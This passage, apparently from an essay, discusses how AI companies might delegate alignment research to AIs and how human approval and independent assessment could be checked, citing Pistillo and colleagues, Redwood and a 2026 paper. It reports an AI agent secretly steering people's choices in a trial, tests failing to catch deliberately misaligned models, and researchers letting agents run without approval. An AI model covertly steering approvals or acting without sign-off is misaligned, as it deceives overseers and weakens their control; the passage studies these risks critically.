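The companies currently decide for themselves. Pistillo and colleagues report that chief executives, chief scientists, responsible scaling officers and safety committees still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. They want companies to disclose which decisions they will always reserve for people, and they want independent or government assessors to examine how companies hand work to AIs. Apollo does such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the recommendation. Pistillo and colleagues don't say which school of alignment research the assessors should come from. If the assessors all came from the empirical camp, the head of the company would get a second opinion based on the same standards as the first.

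A human's approval may also be weak evidence. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the approvers reject.

The head of the company could use the same method to replace some of her guesses about the camps. She could give each panel a mixture of sound research and research with planted mistakes, and measure how often it approved each kind. She would need plenty of examples, because if a panel approved 8 of 20 flawed papers, its true approval rate for flawed papers could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The panels would also have to agree that the planted mistakes were mistakes, and she would learn little about mistakes that nobody knows how to plant. Pistillo and colleagues report that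 standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. A panel that relied on such tests would approve both kinds of model equally often, so its approval would leave her estimate at 30%.

Redwood comes closest to saying whose standards an AI has to meet. It considers the objection that good judgement in this field must be very hard to achieve, given how much safety researchers disagree. It replies that judgement comparable to that of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares would probably be good enough, although the four disagree enormously. Worse judgement within that range might make the work several times less efficient without ruining it. If so, an AI could be fit for the job by one camp's standards and still fail another's, and the head of the company could worry less about a split verdict.

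But Redwood offers this as an opinion, with no test to support it. It also points out that human researchers would bring the same disagreements to the work. That is a fair reply to anyone who would rather leave the work to humans, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. When people are unsure which outlook is best, Redwood suggests combining several, "with some weighting we pick", so the developer would decide how much each camp counts.

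A company might also hand its research over to AIs without asking for a verdict. The roadmap expects companies to keep making their AIs more capable until people are too slow to follow the work, without deliberately deciding to hand it over. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes a small version of this in its own project. Many of the researchers let their AI agents run without asking permission, so that long jobs wouldn't stall waiting for someone to approve each step. The paper calls for clear rules about who accepts the risks and who is accountable, and acknowledges that in practice the researchers had set limits according to what was convenient.
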